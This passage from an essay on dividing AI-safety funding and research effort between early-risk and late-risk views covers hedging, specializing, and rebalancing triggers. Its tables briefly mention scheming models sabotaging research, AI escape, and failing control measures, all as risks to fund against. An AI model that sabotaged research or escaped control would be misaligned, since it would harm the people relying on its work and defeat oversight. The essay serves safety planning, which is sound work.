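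Dickens wants breadth-first plans, in which different actions depend on different conditions. Suppose three approaches each depend on a different condition, and each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding. A plan that needs all three approaches to work has a 12.5% chance of success, while a plan that needs only one has an 87.5% chance. Google DeepMind's plan has some of this breadth, since control is meant to limit the harm if alignment fails. Dickens would like the same breadth within each part of a plan.

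The 87.5% figure is too optimistic for real portfolios because the conditions can fail together. If developers are racing, they may neglect control, ignore theorists and resist a treaty. Dividing the money three ways also makes each approach less likely to work. The number of conditions matters less than the probability that they all hold, as Dickens acknowledges. A plan with two doubtful conditions can be worse than one with eight nearly certain ones.

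A funder can still use his idea to find gaps. For each large grant, the funder can write down the assumption that would make it useless if false, then look for assumptions that many grants share. Control, interpretability and automated research could all fail if companies refused to devote computing power to safety, so a portfolio of all three may be less varied than it looks. A grant for rules that require companies to provide this computing power would add more breadth to that portfolio than a fourth technical programme.

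### Work that both views value, and work that one side opposes

Some projects are useful on either view, often for different reasons:

| Work | Early-risk view | Late-risk view |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of how well people catch errors in AI-written research | Can reveal sabotage by scheming models | Can reveal slop before a laboratory relies on it |
| Verified reports on computing power | Show how fast a company is automating research | Provide a basis for enforcing a halt |
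| Security of model weights | Makes theft and escape harder | Protects the lead time that a slowdown needs |
| Precise statements of theoretical problems | Give early AI better research to do | Advance the theory directly |
| Control research that only prevents early accidents | High value | Low value, or harmful if it speeds up development |
| General AI research agents | Valuable if they help safety research enough | Often harmful, because they bring superintelligence nearer |
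| A long halt on training more capable models | Harmful if better models are needed for safety research | Perhaps the only adequate response |

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that unfinished theory can guide AI systems that do research, even if superintelligence is close. Without that theory, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. So someone who focuses on the risks from early transformative AI can value this work too.

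A project that people on both sides approve of is not necessarily the best choice. If a funder has 60% credence in the early-risk view, a project that adds 0.2 points on either view beats one that adds 0.3 points on the early-risk view and nothing on the other, which is worth 0.18 on average. But a project that adds 0.4 points on the early-risk view alone is worth 0.24, more than either of them. A funder who paid only for work that nobody objects to could miss that project.

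There may be a similar asymmetry in timing. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* expected work for an early arrival of AI to remain fairly useful if AI came late, but work for a late arrival to be less useful if AI came early. If so, that is a reason to lean towards urgent projects. The equivalent claim about stages of capability is more doubtful. Wentworth expects control research to lose most of its value once AI is much more capable than people, however long that takes.

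If some people support a project and others think it is harmful, both groups may do better by bargaining. Suppose one donor plans to spend $1 million on a general research agent, and another plans to spend the same amount lobbying against such agents. Both might prefer to put the $2 million into tests of AI-written research. Karnofsky describes a related agreement that people with different values might make before knowing who would be rich. Under it, whoever ended up with most of the money would fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns.

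### When to specialize

The credence-weighted rule applies to the whole field's effort, so most people and organizations should not use it to divide their own. Suppose the field spends $150 million on empirical work and $50 million on theory and slowing development. A funder with $20 million thinks that empirical work should get 56% of the total, which would be $123 million out of $220 million. The field already spends more than that on empirical work, so this funder should give the whole $20 million to theory and slowing development, even though it thinks the early-risk view is more likely.

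In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argues that the field as a whole should hedge. People who expect future AI to resemble current systems tend to favour experiments, while those without that expectation have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles. She thinks a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She defended MIRI's controversial theoretical work on this basis, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

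Covering a neglected assumption is a weak reason on its own to fund something, since people may neglect the assumption because it is probably false. But Krakovna also listed assumptions that lie between or outside the usual camps, such as that future AI will be only moderately similar to current systems, or will consist of many separately trained parts. Hedging only between the two standard portfolios could miss these possibilities, as well as the period of moderate superintelligence that worries Cotton-Barratt most.

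Individuals have further reasons to specialize. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* advises members of a community to specialize more, spread out more and consider their comparative advantage. Suppose one researcher can produce ten units of empirical work or four of theory in a year, and another can produce six of either. If both split their time evenly, they produce eight units of empirical work and five of theory. If each does only what they are relatively better at, they produce ten and six. The real gain from specializing is probably larger, because it takes a long time to learn either field well.

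A small donor can specialize for similar reasons. Their donations are too small to fully fund the best opportunities on either side, and they will judge projects better after studying one side closely. Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

Specialists have to know what others are doing. If six funders with $20 million each noticed the gap in the example above and filled it independently, theory and slowing development would end up with 53% of the total instead of 44%. To reach 44%, the funders should have given these areas about $91 million of their combined $120 million. Funders can avoid overshooting by publishing their plans, or by agreeing to give to an area only until its total reaches a threshold.

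A researcher can specialize in work suited to one view while believing the other is more likely. Someone with 70% credence in the early-risk view might still do theory because they are good at it and few others are. They should explain this when asked for a risk estimate, or people will count their choice of work as evidence for the late-risk view.

### Rebalancing

The right split may change from year to year. The following procedure is for a funder, but a research organization could use most of it.

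1. Record the credences, the share that each view recommends, and the stakes. Keep these separate, so that it is clear later which of them changed. Note the field's total spending on each kind of work as well, since the funder's own split depends on it.

2. Name the triggers. For each one, write down what would happen, who would decide that it had happened, and how the split would change. These are some examples:

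| Trigger | What it changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Control measures fail outside tests on the newest models | The early risk rises | More for control and security; support for an earlier pause |
| Reviewers miss most of the errors planted in AI-written research | Returns to automated research fall | More for methods of checking, human theory and slowing development |
| Findings about training hold for three new generations of models | Returns to empirical work rise | More for experiments on near-human models |
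| The United States and China begin inspecting each other's data centres | Lead time may grow from months to years | More for serial theory and training researchers |
| The leading company's lead shrinks to a few weeks | Plan C becomes less likely and Plan D more likely | More for cheap methods that a small team can use |

The roadmap for *AI 2040* has similar branches for a company. If its control techniques are failing or it has a large lead, the company might pause before its AI is capable enough for a handoff. If its security is so poor that Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods, the company loses little by slowing down early, because its competitors slow down too.

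3. Set review dates, perhaps every six months, and hold an extra review when a trigger occurs. At each review, update the credences by how much more likely the new evidence was on one view than on the other. If it was twice as likely on the late-risk view, credence in the early-risk view falls from 60% to 43%, and the share for empirical work falls from 56% to 46%. Existing grants limit how fast the funder can move. If two thirds of next year's spending is already committed at the old split, only about 25% of the new grants should go to empirical work. Shorter grants would make changes easier, but they would also make it harder for theorists to start work that takes years.

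4. Keep a reserve only if the funder is likely to learn something before spending it. In the running example, learning for certain which view is true before spending anything would be worth about as much as having 20% more money. Holding back 10% of the budget for a year would be worth about 5% of the budget if the year's evidence settled the question, and nothing if the funder learned nothing.

The cost of waiting depends on how soon transformative AI might arrive. Ord estimates about a one in five chance within five years, or roughly 4% a year. If money unspent when it arrives were useless, a 10% reserve would cost about 0.4% of the budget, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of settling the question were at least one in twelve. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that timeline, the same reserve would cost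 about 3% of the budget, and the chance of settling the question would have to be above one half. Both figures overstate the cost if the money could still buy useful AI labour after automation.

The reserve also needs an expiry date. If no trigger has occurred by then, the funder should spend the money at the current split. Otherwise, the funder could easily keep waiting for better evidence until there is no time left to use it.
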